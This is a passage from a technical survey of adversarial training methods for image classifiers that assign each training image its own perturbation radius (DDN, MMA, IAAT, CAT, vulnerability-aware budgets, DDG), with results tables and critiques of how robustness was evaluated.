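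The corruption test used 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Fixed-ball training lowered average accuracy by 2 points compared with ordinary training, whereas MPA raised it by 1.3 and ICNN-DRO by 0.9. The improvement came from the severe corruptions. At the highest level, MPA scored 74.51% and ICNN-DRO 73.95%, compared with 68.41% for ordinary training. At the lowest level, ordinary training led with 91.50%, about two points ahead of both. Ordinary training also did best on two newer sets of uncorrupted photographs, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, scoring 87.12% and 83.14%, compared with 82.56% and 80.12% for ICNN-DRO and 80.28% and 76.81% for fixed-ball training.

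MPA took 5.5 times as long as fixed-ball training, and ICNN-DRO took 6.1 times as long. According to the main text, ICNN-DRO was faster than every other DRO baseline, but PA took only a third as long as ICNN-DRO. The main text presents the runtimes as totals, while the appendix describes them as times per epoch on four A100 GPUs. The ratios are the same either way. A developer could instead use the extra computation to train a larger network with a fixed ball.

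### A task with two dimensions

The cart-and-pole task suits the theory much better. The attacker changes only the pole's mass and length, so a batch of 64 settings covers the space well, and a point found for one setting can be a useful start for another. There are also no class labels to preserve. The controller had to balance the pole for up to 1,000 steps, and the table gives the average number of steps with λ = 1.

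| Training | Original physics | Heavier pole | Shorter pole | Stronger gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 186 | 179 | 156 | 158 |
| Fixed limit | 345 | 286 | 240 | 244 |
| PA | 342 | 279 | 236 | 238 |
| MPA | 570 | 426 | 342 | 340 |
| ICNN-DRO | 829 | 725 | 562 | 473 |

PA again did slightly worse than the fixed limit. MPA and ICNN-DRO took the top two places in all seven environments at each of the three penalties tested. PA's estimated Monge gap was about 0.02 at λ = 1, compared with roughly a millionth for MPA, so wasted distance is a more plausible explanation here than on CIFAR-10. However, PA's estimate at λ = 0.1 is negative, which is impossible for a true Monge gap, so the estimates should be treated with caution. The reported standard errors cover 1,000 test runs of each controller and do not measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

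## DDN and MMA, which train at the decision boundary

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) and max-margin adversarial (MMA) training move each training image just far enough for the network to misclassify it. Each image's perturbation radius is therefore its margin, the distance to the nearest misclassified point.

Perturbing images to the decision boundary gives nearly the opposite pattern to WRM. Suppose the margin loss (the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score) is linear around an image. If the right class leads by m and the loss has gradient norm g, the boundary is at distance m/g. With a lead of 0.5, the images with gradient norms 2 and 0.4 have margins of 0.25 and 1.25. At γ = 4, WRM would move them by 0.25 and 0.05. As training flattens the loss, WRM's perturbations shrink, while the margins and the perturbations needed to reach the boundary grow, so DDN and MMA both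 need a cap on perturbation size.

### The DDN attack

Rony and colleagues designed DDN to find the nearest misclassified image without a penalty weight. The best weight varies between images and changes with adversarial training, so a weight that suits a network early in training may be wrong later.

DDN uses the gradient only to choose a direction and sets the length by trial and error. It starts at the original image with a length of 1 and repeats these steps:

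1. Scale the loss gradient to a fixed length α and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the network misclassified the previous image, cut the allowed length by 5%. Otherwise, raise it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly that length, and clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1.

The attack returns the shortest perturbation that succeeded. Suppose the direction is already right and the margin is 0.8. The lengths run 1.05, 1.00, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.77. The attack fails at 0.77, so the next length is 0.81. The attack then alternates between the two sides of the boundary. Each pair of steps multiplies the length by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, so the successful lengths fall slowly towards 0.8.

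On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 steps of DDN took 4.7 seconds and found perturbations with an average L2 norm of 0.150. The Carlini-Wagner attack took about 30 minutes and averaged 0.154. DDN's speed makes it practical for training.

For CIFAR-10, Rony and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on ordinary images for 200 epochs and then on images perturbed by DDN for 30. They capped the perturbation at an L2 norm of 1, so an image with a margin of 0.3 moves by about 0.3 and one with a margin of 2 moves by 1. If the network already misclassifies an image, every step succeeds and the perturbation shrinks to almost zero.

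The DDN-trained network had 89.0% clean accuracy. Under the strongest of three attacks on each image, its accuracy was 67.6% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 39.9% at 1.0, compared with 56.1% and 24.4% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison favors DDN because Mądry and colleagues trained their network against L-infinity attacks.

### Why lowering the loss at the boundary widens the margin

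DDN training relies on the intuition that training on the nearest misclassified point pushes the boundary away. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) supports this intuition with a derivation. Danskin's theorem does not help here because the set of misclassified points depends on the weights, whereas a fixed perturbation ball does not.

Let L(δ, θ) be the margin loss at x + δ, and let δ* be the shortest perturbation at which L reaches zero. The margin d is the length of δ*. When the weights change slightly, δ* has to move so that the loss there stays at zero. The direct effect of the weights on the loss and the effect of moving δ* must therefore cancel. At the nearest boundary point under the L2 norm, the loss gradient points in the same direction as δ* and has length g, so moving δ* changes the loss by g times the change in d. This gives

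∇L + g ∇d = 0, or ∇d = −(1/g) ∇L

where both gradients are with respect to the weights and are taken at δ*. A weight update that lowers the loss at the boundary point by a small amount a moves the boundary out by about a/g. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the paper draws the same conclusion.)

The derivation requires a unique nearest boundary point and a smooth loss and norm. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove the weaker result that some change to the weights both lowers the loss at δ* and widens the margin.

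### The MMA objective and the boundary search

MMA aims to minimise

sum over correctly classified images of max(0, d_max − d) + β · sum over misclassified images of CE(x, y)

The cap d_max stops training from widening a margin that has already reached d_max. A misclassified image has a margin of zero, and small changes to the weights leave it at zero, so the margin provides no gradient to train on. MMA therefore trains on the unaltered image with cross-entropy until the network classifies it correctly.

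The margin loss gave unstable gradients, because the leading wrong class can change abruptly. Ding and colleagues replace the highest wrong-class score with a soft maximum over the wrong classes. The resulting loss is zero where the right class has a probability of one half. With ten classes, the right class can still win with a lower probability, so the points where the loss is zero lie on or inside the true decision boundary, and MMA slightly underestimates margins.

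The gradient of the softened loss is parallel to that of cross-entropy, so MMA uses cross-entropy to update the model's weights. This update omits the factor 1/g, so it emphasizes images whose loss is steep at the boundary more than exact gradient ascent on the average margin would.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Separate the images in the batch that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
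2. For each correct image, run ten steps of PGD in a ball whose radius is the margin found in the previous epoch.
3. If the attack failed, search further out in the same direction, up to 1.05 times d_max. If it succeeded, search back towards the original image. Ten halvings of the interval locate the boundary.
4. Store the new margin, and keep the perturbed image for training only if the margin is below d_max.
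5. Update the weights with cross-entropy on the perturbed images and the unaltered ones.

Reusing the old margin helps because the highest-loss point in a ball is the nearest boundary point only when the ball's radius equals the margin. If the search finds no boundary, MMA treats the margin as very large and leaves out the perturbed image.

Early versions of MMA left the unaltered copies of correctly classified images out of the loss. The loss around the images became so flat that PGD had trouble finding the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues therefore added ordinary cross-entropy on all the unaltered images, with one third of the total weight, which made the loss steeper and the training attack stronger.

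### Fixed-radius training as a bound on the margin

The same analysis applies to training with a fixed radius ε. An update lowers the highest loss in the ball from some level ρ, so the network must now move further from the image before its loss reaches ρ. Whether this helps the margin depends on where ρ lies:

- If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ is negative. The loss reaches ρ before it reaches zero, so the distance to ρ is a lower bound on the margin, and training raises that bound.
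- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero, and training widens the margin itself.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ is positive. The distance to ρ is an upper bound, and raising an upper bound need not widen the margin.

For example, suppose each input is a single number and the margin loss at distance s to the right of a training point is 0.5s − 2. The loss reaches zero at s = 4, and moving left only lowers it, so the margin is 4. The table shows one possible update for each training radius, and each update lowers the loss at its radius by 0.5.

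| Training radius | Loss at that radius | New loss function | Distance to the old loss level | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 → −1.5 | s − 3.5 | 2 → 2.5 | 4 → 3.5 |
| 4 | 0 → −0.5 | s − 4.5 | 4 → 4.5 | 4 → 4.5 |
| 8 | 2 → 1.5 | 0.3s − 0.9 | 8 → 9.7 | 4 → 3 |

The updates at radii 2 and 8 were chosen as bad cases, and others would widen the margin. At radius 2, the margin can shrink no further than the new lower bound of 2.5, while at radius 8 it can shrink to zero. At radius 4, which equals the margin, every update that lowers the highest loss in the ball widens the margin. MMA tries to keep each image's radius equal to its margin by resetting the radius at every step.

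Ding and colleagues tested this account on CIFAR-10 by tracking the margins of 500 training images. After fixed-ball training at an L2 radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA with a cap of 3.0. The networks probably misclassified many of these images, since the fixed-ball network also got 35% of unaltered test images wrong.

The theory also suggests starting with a small radius, while margins are small. Fixed-ball training at an L-infinity radius of 24/255 gave a clean accuracy of 10.9%, about the level of random guessing. Growing the radius from zero over the first 50 epochs raised clean accuracy to 58.4%. This schedule uses the same radius for every image, so some of the benefit of matching radius to margin doesn't require a separate radius for each image.

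### First results on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-4 networks and tested each with ten 100-step PGD attacks, plus 310 attacks per image that they had generated against other networks. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed. The caps and radii in the first column are in units of 1/255. The TRADES network was downloaded and has a larger architecture.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
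|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ball, 8 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| Fixed ball, 12 | 77.86% | 63.88% | 48.22% | 32.13% | 18.67% | 4.05% |
| Fixed ball, 16 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| MMA, cap 12 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% | 1.43% |
| MMA, cap 20 | 86.56% | 66.92% | 46.89% | 29.83% | 16.55% | 3.25% |
| MMA, cap 32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
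| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

MMA's main advantage was at large attack radii. With a cap of 32, it matched the fixed ball of radius 12 at 12/255 and above, and its clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher. MMA was also much less sensitive to its cap than fixed-ball training was to its radius. Raising the cap from 12 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, while doubling the fixed radius from 8 to 16 lowered it by 16. But at the standard 8/255, MMA led the fixed ball of radius 8 by only 0.7 points, and a second MMA network trained with a different random seed scored 45.95%, below the fixed ball.

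The L2 results include the DDN network, whose WideResNet-28-10 is larger than the others:

| Training | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ball, 0.5 | 89.10% | 65.61% | 33.21% | 11.25% | 2.31% |
| Fixed ball, 1.0 | 83.25% | 66.69% | 46.08% | 26.05% | 11.92% |
| DDN, cap 1.0 | 89.05% | 66.51% | 39.02% | 16.60% | 5.02% |
| MMA, cap 1.0 | 88.02% | 66.18% | 37.75% | 15.58% | 4.74% |
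| MMA, cap 2.0 | 84.22% | 65.91% | 45.66% | 27.40% | 14.18% |
| MMA, cap 3.0 | 82.11% | 64.22% | 46.41% | 30.23% | 17.85% |

DDN and MMA performed nearly the same with equal caps. DDN had about the same clean accuracy as the fixed ball of radius 0.5, but its robust accuracy at a test radius of 1.0 was nearly 6 points higher. MMA with a cap of 2.0 was close to the fixed ball of radius 1.0 throughout, so a well-chosen fixed radius gives most of the benefit.

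### MMA under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the MMA network trained with a cap of 32. Its accuracy at 8/255 fell from the published 47.18% to 41.44%. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% and also had higher clean accuracy, at 87.14%. Mądry's network is larger, but Wong and colleagues' ResNet-18 also did better than MMA, at 43.21%.

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, removed the difference in size by training a WideResNet-34-10 with each method:

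| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ball | 86.21% | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| MMA | 86.29% | 57.12% | 44.52% |

Fakorede and colleagues state that MMA failed to improve on standard adversarial training against strong attacks such as AutoAttack. MMA scored one point higher than standard adversarial training under PGD but more than seven points lower under AutoAttack. Fakorede and colleagues were promoting a less computationally demanding rule for setting each image's radius, and they trained MMA with their own learning rate and weight decay, which may not have suited it. But Croce and Hein found the same weakness in the MMA network that Ding and colleagues released.

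Most of the drop comes from how the attack chooses a wrong class. Plain PGD is untargeted, so it pushes towards whichever wrong class scores highest at the time. AutoAttack's targeted version tries each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Against the MMA network, Croce and Hein's untargeted attack on the scale-free loss left 50.26% accuracy, and the targeted one left 41.74%. For Mądry's network, the figures were 46.03% and 44.28%. So for many images, the MMA network has a reachable wrong class that the untargeted attack misses. All the PGD attacks in the original evaluation were untargeted.

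*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes one way this can happen. The gradient of the margin loss combines a term that raises a wrong class's score with a term that lowers the right class's score. If the second term is much larger and points in the opposite direction, the attack follows it to an input where the right class's score is lower but still the highest. Its experiments show this effect in several other defences, and it is a plausible explanation for MMA.

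In the original MMA paper, attacks made for other networks fooled the MMA network on images where direct attacks had failed, lowering its accuracy from 50.20% to 47.18% at 8/255 and from 30.01% to 18.91% at 16/255. Such attacks changed the accuracy of the fixed-ball network of radius 8 by at most 0.04 points at either radius. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who has never seen it, so the direct attacks on MMA were missing many adversarial examples. Ding and colleagues considered hidden gradients unlikely because a gradient-free attack on 100 images found nothing that PGD had missed, but that attack could have been too weak. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, left the same MMA network with 55.53% accuracy when used alone.

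MMA's training procedure may have contributed to the problem. It measures margins with untargeted PGD, and if PGD finds no adversarial example, the image drops out of the adversarial part of the loss. The network can therefore satisfy the objective by making the boundary hard for PGD to find, without moving it. Ding and colleagues also chose the final version of each network by its average margin on held-out images, measured with the same search. This explanation fits the flat loss they observed, but no one has tested it by retraining MMA with a targeted search.

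Azizmalayeri and Rohban, who used both methods as baselines, objected to training on examples that barely cross the boundary. That weakness would also lower accuracy under PGD, so it does not explain the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack.

The L2 results held up much better. At a radius of 0.5, AutoAttack lowered DDN's accuracy from 67.6% to 66.44% and that of MMA with a cap of 1.0 from 66.18% to 66.09%. These conditions were easier for the original attacks, since adding transferred attacks had also made almost no difference there. With a cap of 3.0 and a test radius of 2.0, AutoAttack lowered MMA's accuracy from 22.07% to 17.85%, so MMA's advantage at large radii may be overstated in L2 as well. Even at 0.5, training with a fixed ball did slightly better. A PreActResNet-18 that Leslie Rice and colleagues trained with early stopping, a much smaller network than DDN's, had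 67.68% accuracy under AutoAttack and 88.67% on clean images.

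## Rules that give each training example its own radius

MMA searches for the decision boundary around each image at every training step. Instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), which Balaji and colleagues proposed in 2019, stores a radius for each training image and adjusts it slightly once per epoch, depending on whether PGD can fool the network. Several later methods instead compute the radius from the network's predictions. Most of the rules give larger radii to images the network classifies confidently, but one gives those images smaller radii.

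### The IAAT update

An earlier method also varied the radius during training. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019), the attacker starts with a small radius and multiplies it by a constant until the attack succeeds or the radius reaches a maximum. The aim was to avoid a sharp loss of robustness just beyond a single training radius. That search starts afresh each time, whereas IAAT remembers the radius ε from the previous epoch and updates it as follows:

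1. Run PGD at radius ε + γ. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the candidate radius is ε + γ.
2. Otherwise, run PGD at ε. If the network is correct, the candidate is ε.
3. If both attacks succeed, the candidate is ε − γ.
4. Store (1 − β)ε + β × candidate as the new radius.
5. Train on the image perturbed within the new radius. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, train on that image instead.

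On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, γ is 1.9/255 and β is 0.1. The other radii here are also in units of 1/255 unless they appear as decimals. Because of the smoothing in step 4, a radius either changes by only 0.19/255 per epoch or stays the same. The table follows an invented image whose margin grows during training.

| Epoch after warm-up | Margin | Stored radius | Attack at radius + 1.9 | Attack at radius | New radius |
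|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 8.00 | succeeds | succeeds | 7.81 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 7.81 | succeeds | succeeds | 7.62 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 7.62 | succeeds | fails | 7.62 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 7.62 | fails | not needed | 7.81 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 7.81 | fails | not needed | 8.00 |

If the margin stopped changing, the radius would settle within 1.9 units below the margin. IAAT therefore tends to train on perturbed examples just inside the decision boundary, while MMA uses examples on the boundary. The search also needs one or two extra attacks per image.

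At the start of training, the network's predictions are almost random, so nearly every attack succeeds and the radii would shrink quickly. To prevent this, IAAT begins with a warm-up of 5 to 10 epochs of ordinary adversarial training at radius 8. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, skipping the warm-up raised clean accuracy from 68.80% to 75.48% but lowered accuracy under 1,000-step PGD from 24.36% to 13.71%. With the warm-up, the average radius rose during training and levelled off at about 11.

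### Accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet

Balaji and colleagues compared IAAT with a fixed ball of radius 8, using 1,000-step PGD at radius 8 with two random restarts.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy, fixed → IAAT | PGD accuracy, fixed → IAAT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.20% → 87.26% | 42.36% → 41.16% |
| WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.85% → 91.34% | 44.84% → 46.54% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 55.11% → 63.90% | 19.91% → 17.11% |
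| WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-100 | 59.58% → 68.80% | 25.49% → 24.36% |

IAAT raised clean accuracy by 4 to 9 points and changed robust accuracy by less than 3. Elsewhere, the paper reports a clean accuracy of 90.67% for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet. A smaller fixed radius also raises clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained fixed-ball networks at every whole radius from 1 to 8 for comparison. IAAT gave a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than these networks did. It also raised the WideResNet's average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77.99% to 83.13%.

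The WideResNet's gain under PGD on CIFAR-10 is less certain. When attacks were generated on an independently trained copy of each network, the model trained with IAAT scored 58.20% and the one trained with a fixed ball scored 62.77%. The paper predates AutoAttack and reports only PGD attacks.

On ImageNet, the fixed radius was 16. IAAT used γ = 4, a minimum radius of 4, and a 30-epoch warm-up at the fixed radius. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

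| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ball, 16 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| IAAT | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

IAAT gained almost 12 points on clean images and lost 13 at the largest radius. Two larger ResNets showed the same pattern. A fixed radius such as 8 might have produced a similar trade-off, but the paper includes no such baseline for ImageNet. Each attack also targeted one randomly chosen wrong class, and such attacks are easier to resist than those that succeed with any wrong class.

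### Customised adversarial training

Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, argue that changing the radius should also change the label. In a two-class problem, a good classifier should give an image on the decision boundary a probability of 50% for each class, yet ordinary adversarial training demands 100% for the original class. Customised adversarial training (CAT) therefore mixes the label y with random probabilities as the radius grows:

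softened label = (1 − cε) · y + cε · u

Here u is a random probability distribution over the classes. With c = 10 and the maximum radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), u has a weight of 31%. On CIFAR-10, the correct class then keeps a probability of 72% on average.

Each image's radius ε starts at zero. Whenever the image comes up in training, PGD attacks it at ε + 0.005, and the radius grows by 0.005 if the attack fails. If the attack succeeds, the 2020 version leaves the radius unchanged, while Cheng and colleagues' 2022 version resets it to zero. Suppose PGD can fool the network only at distances of 0.012 or more, so the attacks at 0.005 and 0.010 fail and the one at 0.015 succeeds. The 2020 rule then keeps the radius at 0.010, and the 2022 rule returns it to zero. The 2022 algorithm still trains on the image that fooled the network, but with the original label because the radius is now zero.

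An ablation on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, an older image network, separates the effect of the radii from the effect of the labels. The test attack was PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ball | 80.32% | 36.63% |
| Fixed ball with softened labels | 80.25% | 43.0% |
| Individual radii only | 87.91% | 38.59% |
| CAT | 84.22% | 75.54% |

Individual radii raised clean accuracy by 7.6 points and robust accuracy by 2, much like IAAT. Robust accuracy jumped only when CAT combined individual radii with softened labels, and that jump is suspicious. With 1,000 steps and 20 restarts, another CAT network scored 75.17% against PGD on cross-entropy but 50.08% against an attack on Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. The fixed-ball network scored 36.12% and 36.8% against the same two attacks. Any attack gives an upper bound, so the CAT network's robust accuracy is at most about 50%.

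Softened labels are a likely cause of the gap. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that label smoothing alone could give a WideResNet up to 75% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, but that the network failed against attacks generated on an ordinary network. In that kind of test, run by Cheng and colleagues, CAT's VGG-16 scored 86.58%, compared with 79.13% for the fixed ball. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that label smoothing hid weaknesses mainly when the training attack had one step, and CAT's training attack has ten. CAT may therefore have a real advantage over its baseline, but the CAT paper reports no AutoAttack result that would show how large it is.

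The WideResNet results should be read with the same caution. The paper's introduction cites 93.48% clean accuracy, 73% under PGD and 71% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the first and last figures come from different networks. The network with 93.48% clean accuracy scored 61.88% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The one that scored 71.67% under that attack was trained with an extra margin loss and had 89.61% clean accuracy.

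### Vulnerability-aware budgets

Fakorede and colleagues replace the search with a formula that needs only the network's predictions on the unaltered image. Their first rule, the margin-weighted perturbation budget (MWPB), is

ε = 8/255 · exp(α · d), where d = (probability of the correct class) − (highest probability of a wrong class)

The second, the standard-deviation-weighted perturbation budget (SDWPB), has the same form but measures how far all the class probabilities lie from that of the correct class:

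d = √( average over the classes k of (p_k − p_y)² )

With PGD training on CIFAR-10, the weight α is 0.58 for MWPB and 0.62 for SDWPB. These values give the following radii for ten classes.

| Prediction on the unaltered image | MWPB radius | SDWPB radius |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and correct | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| 50% correct class, 50% one wrong class | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| 10% for every class | 8.0 | 8.0 |
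| Certain and wrong | 4.5 | 9.7 |

Both rules assign the largest radii to images the network classifies correctly and confidently. SDWPB never assigns a radius below 8, and it gives a confidently misclassified image a larger radius than an image on which the network is undecided. This seems inconsistent with Fakorede and colleagues' aim of using smaller perturbations for vulnerable images.

They support the rules with two theorems. The first is that when two images are attacked with the same radius ε, the loss increases more for the image with the higher clean loss. The proof treats the loss as linear, so the increase is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. It then relies on a lemma that a higher loss always means a larger gradient. The lemma need not hold for a deep network, because the gradient also depends on how sensitive the network's scores are to the image's pixels, and a badly misclassified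 image can lie where the loss is nearly flat.

The second theorem, that a larger radius allows a higher loss, is nearly self-evident because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Together, the theorems explain why an image the model classifies confidently might need a larger radius to produce a high training loss. They do not show that training this way improves robustness on new images.

Fakorede and colleagues train for 80 epochs with a fixed radius of 4 and use their formulas for the last 30. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for PGD training, averaged over three runs.

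| Network | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Fixed ball | 84.10% | 52.72% | 47.95% |
| | MWPB | 83.78% | 56.25% | 49.96% |
| | SDWPB | 83.56% | 56.69% | 50.01% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Fixed ball | 86.21% | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| | MWPB | 86.82% | 59.18% | 54.16% |
| | SDWPB | 86.09% | 59.36% | 54.08% |

The gains of about two points under AutoAttack are more convincing than results based on PGD alone. MWPB also raised the WideResNet's AutoAttack accuracy from 53.06% to 54.38% with TRADES and from 51.11% to 53.80% with MART, and clean accuracy rose in both cases. On Tiny ImageNet, MWPB raised a PGD-trained ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 48.83% to 51.21% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 17.91% to 19.75%.

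The warm-up accounts for much of the clean accuracy. Without it, the MWPB WideResNet had 84.39% clean accuracy, 1.8 points below the fixed-ball baseline, and 53.87% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the warm-up and α = 0.1, which keeps every radius between 7.2 and 8.8 and so nearly fixed, it had 88.93% clean accuracy and 51.67% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 2.7 points above the baseline's, with almost the same robustness. Raising α to 0.58 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points and reduced clean accuracy by 2.1 points.

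That second step also enlarges the radii of most images. Training with a fixed radius above 8 and the same warm-up would test whether individual radii matter, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. Some indirect evidence suggests that they do. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, enlarging a fixed training radius from 8.8 to 9.6 raised robust accuracy only from 51.65% to 51.81%.

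### Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling

Mitkiy, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling*, combine three signals in one score:

ε = ε_min + λσ, where σ = a·g + b·H + c·u

Here g is the norm of the loss gradient, used as a sign that the boundary is close. H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The third signal, u, is the variance of the predictions over three passes with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The method rescales each signal to between 0 and 1 within the batch, and the weights a, b and c sum to 1.

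Every term raises the radius of images that are difficult for the network. The paper does not report its settings, so suppose for illustration that ε_min = 4, λ = 8 and the weights are equal. An image with rescaled signals of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.0 gets a radius of 4.8, and one with 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9 gets 11.2. The rescaling makes an image's radius depend on the other images in its batch.

Replacing a fixed radius with individual ones provably changes the average worst-case loss by at most L times the average change in radius, where L limits how fast the loss can rise. This bound holds for any assignment of radii, including the reverse of the one proposed, so it does not support giving larger radii to difficult images.

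With a WideResNet-34-10, Mitkiy and colleagues report these results at 8/255:

| Data | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed ball | 83.2% | 47.1% | 44.8% |
| | Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling | 85.0% | 55.2% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fixed ball | 59.3% | 27.6% | 25.9% |
| | Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling | 62.4% | 33.5% | 30.8% |

Most of the 8-point gain under AutoAttack seems to come from a weak baseline. The gain is 1.2 points, with lower clean accuracy, against the fixed-ball network of the same architecture that Fakorede and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Removing the gradient term from the score lowered accuracy under PGD from 55.2% to 52.5%, a larger drop than from removing either of the other two terms. The paper's reference list gives the wrong authors for IAAT and MMA, and the results would be hard to reproduce without the paper's settings.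 I would give the results little weight until someone reproduces them.

### Confidence ranks in fast training

Fast adversarial training saves time by using a one-step attack. It risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the one-step attack but loses nearly all its robustness to PGD. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this partly to low-confidence images, those whose correct class gets a low predicted probability. They split each batch into four groups by confidence and doubled the radius for one group to 16. Training tolerated the larger radius on high-confidence images but was more prone to catastrophic overfitting when it was applied to low-confidence ones.

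Their method, Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance (DDG), sets the radius from an image's confidence rank r in a batch of 128:

ε = 8/255 + κ · [ tanh(r − 8) − tanh(120 − r) ], with κ = 2/255

Tanh rises quickly from −1 to 1 around zero, so the formula produces three levels of radius. Images with the lowest ranks get a radius of about 4, those with the highest get about 12, and the 110 or so in between get almost exactly 8. The paper says the ranks run from most to least confident, which would give the least confident images the largest radii. Its stated aim is the opposite, so the ranks must run from least to most confident.

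DDG also changes the labels of images on which the attack fools the network, and it adds a term that penalises differences between the network's outputs before and after the attack step. The closest fixed-radius baseline is TDAT, an earlier fast method that DDG builds on. The table gives ResNet-18 results at 8/255 for the best epoch of each run.

| Data | Clean, TDAT → DDG | 10-step PGD, TDAT → DDG | AutoAttack, TDAT → DDG |
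|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.46% → 82.67% | 56.36% → 60.44% | 48.06% → 48.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.32% → 57.98% | 33.56% → 34.42% | 26.61% → 26.54% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 42.51% → 43.44% | 23.98% → 24.35% | 16.64% → 16.85% |

The 4-point gain under PGD on CIFAR-10 disappears under AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues suggest that sharper class boundaries make it harder to push an image towards any wrong class but can make it easier to push it towards a particular one. The individual radii help a little. In an ablation that kept DDG's other changes, restoring the fixed radius lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on clean images, 0.9 points under PGD and 0.3 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

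### Easy images or hard ones

The next table shows changes on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, relative to each paper's own fixed-radius baseline. The CAT results use VGG-16, the DDG results use ResNet-18, and the rest use WideResNets. CAT and DDG also alter the labels, so their results include the effect of that change.

| Rule | Images with larger radii | Radii | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
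| IAAT | those that resist PGD | average about 11 | +4.5 | not reported |
| CAT | those that resist PGD | 0 to 8 | +5.1 | not reported |
| MWPB | confidently correct | 4.5 to 14.3 | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| SDWPB | mostly confidently correct | 8 to 14.4 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling | steep loss, uncertain prediction | not reported | +1.8 | +8.3 |
| DDG | confidently correct | 4 to 12 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

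Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling is the exception. Like WRM's penalty, its gradient term moves images with a steep loss further. Two other methods also focus on difficult images but don't enlarge their radii. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) saves computation by attacking only selected images, such as those near the boundary, because images the model already classifies confidently add little robustness. *Everyone Matters* proposes a method that moves the boundary away faster from images with small margins.

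Margins on training images are a poor guide to margins on new ones. When Cheng and colleagues trained VGG-16 at a radius of 0.01, it resisted attacks of that size on 99.96% of training images but 69.79% of test images. Training on easy images at a larger radius might therefore provide a useful safety margin. For example, an image with a margin of 12 already counts as robust at a test radius of 8, but training on it at 14 could still help. Enlarging the radius for every image did not help in the VGG-16 experiment, where training at 0.03 lowered test accuracy under attacks of size 0.01 to 66.04%.

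Reducing the radius wherever the network fails is riskier. A smaller radius puts less pressure on the network to widen the margin, so the margin may stay small and keep the radius small in turn, while the test attack still uses the full 8/255. IAAT's results without a warm-up fit this pattern, since radii that shrank early left the final network much less robust. MART also reports that robust accuracy dropped sharply when the 13% of training images that a network had misclassified were left unperturbed. Cheng and colleagues' own generalisation bound gives a reason to widen the smallest margins, because it depends on the average of one over the margin and the images with the smallest margins therefore dominate it.

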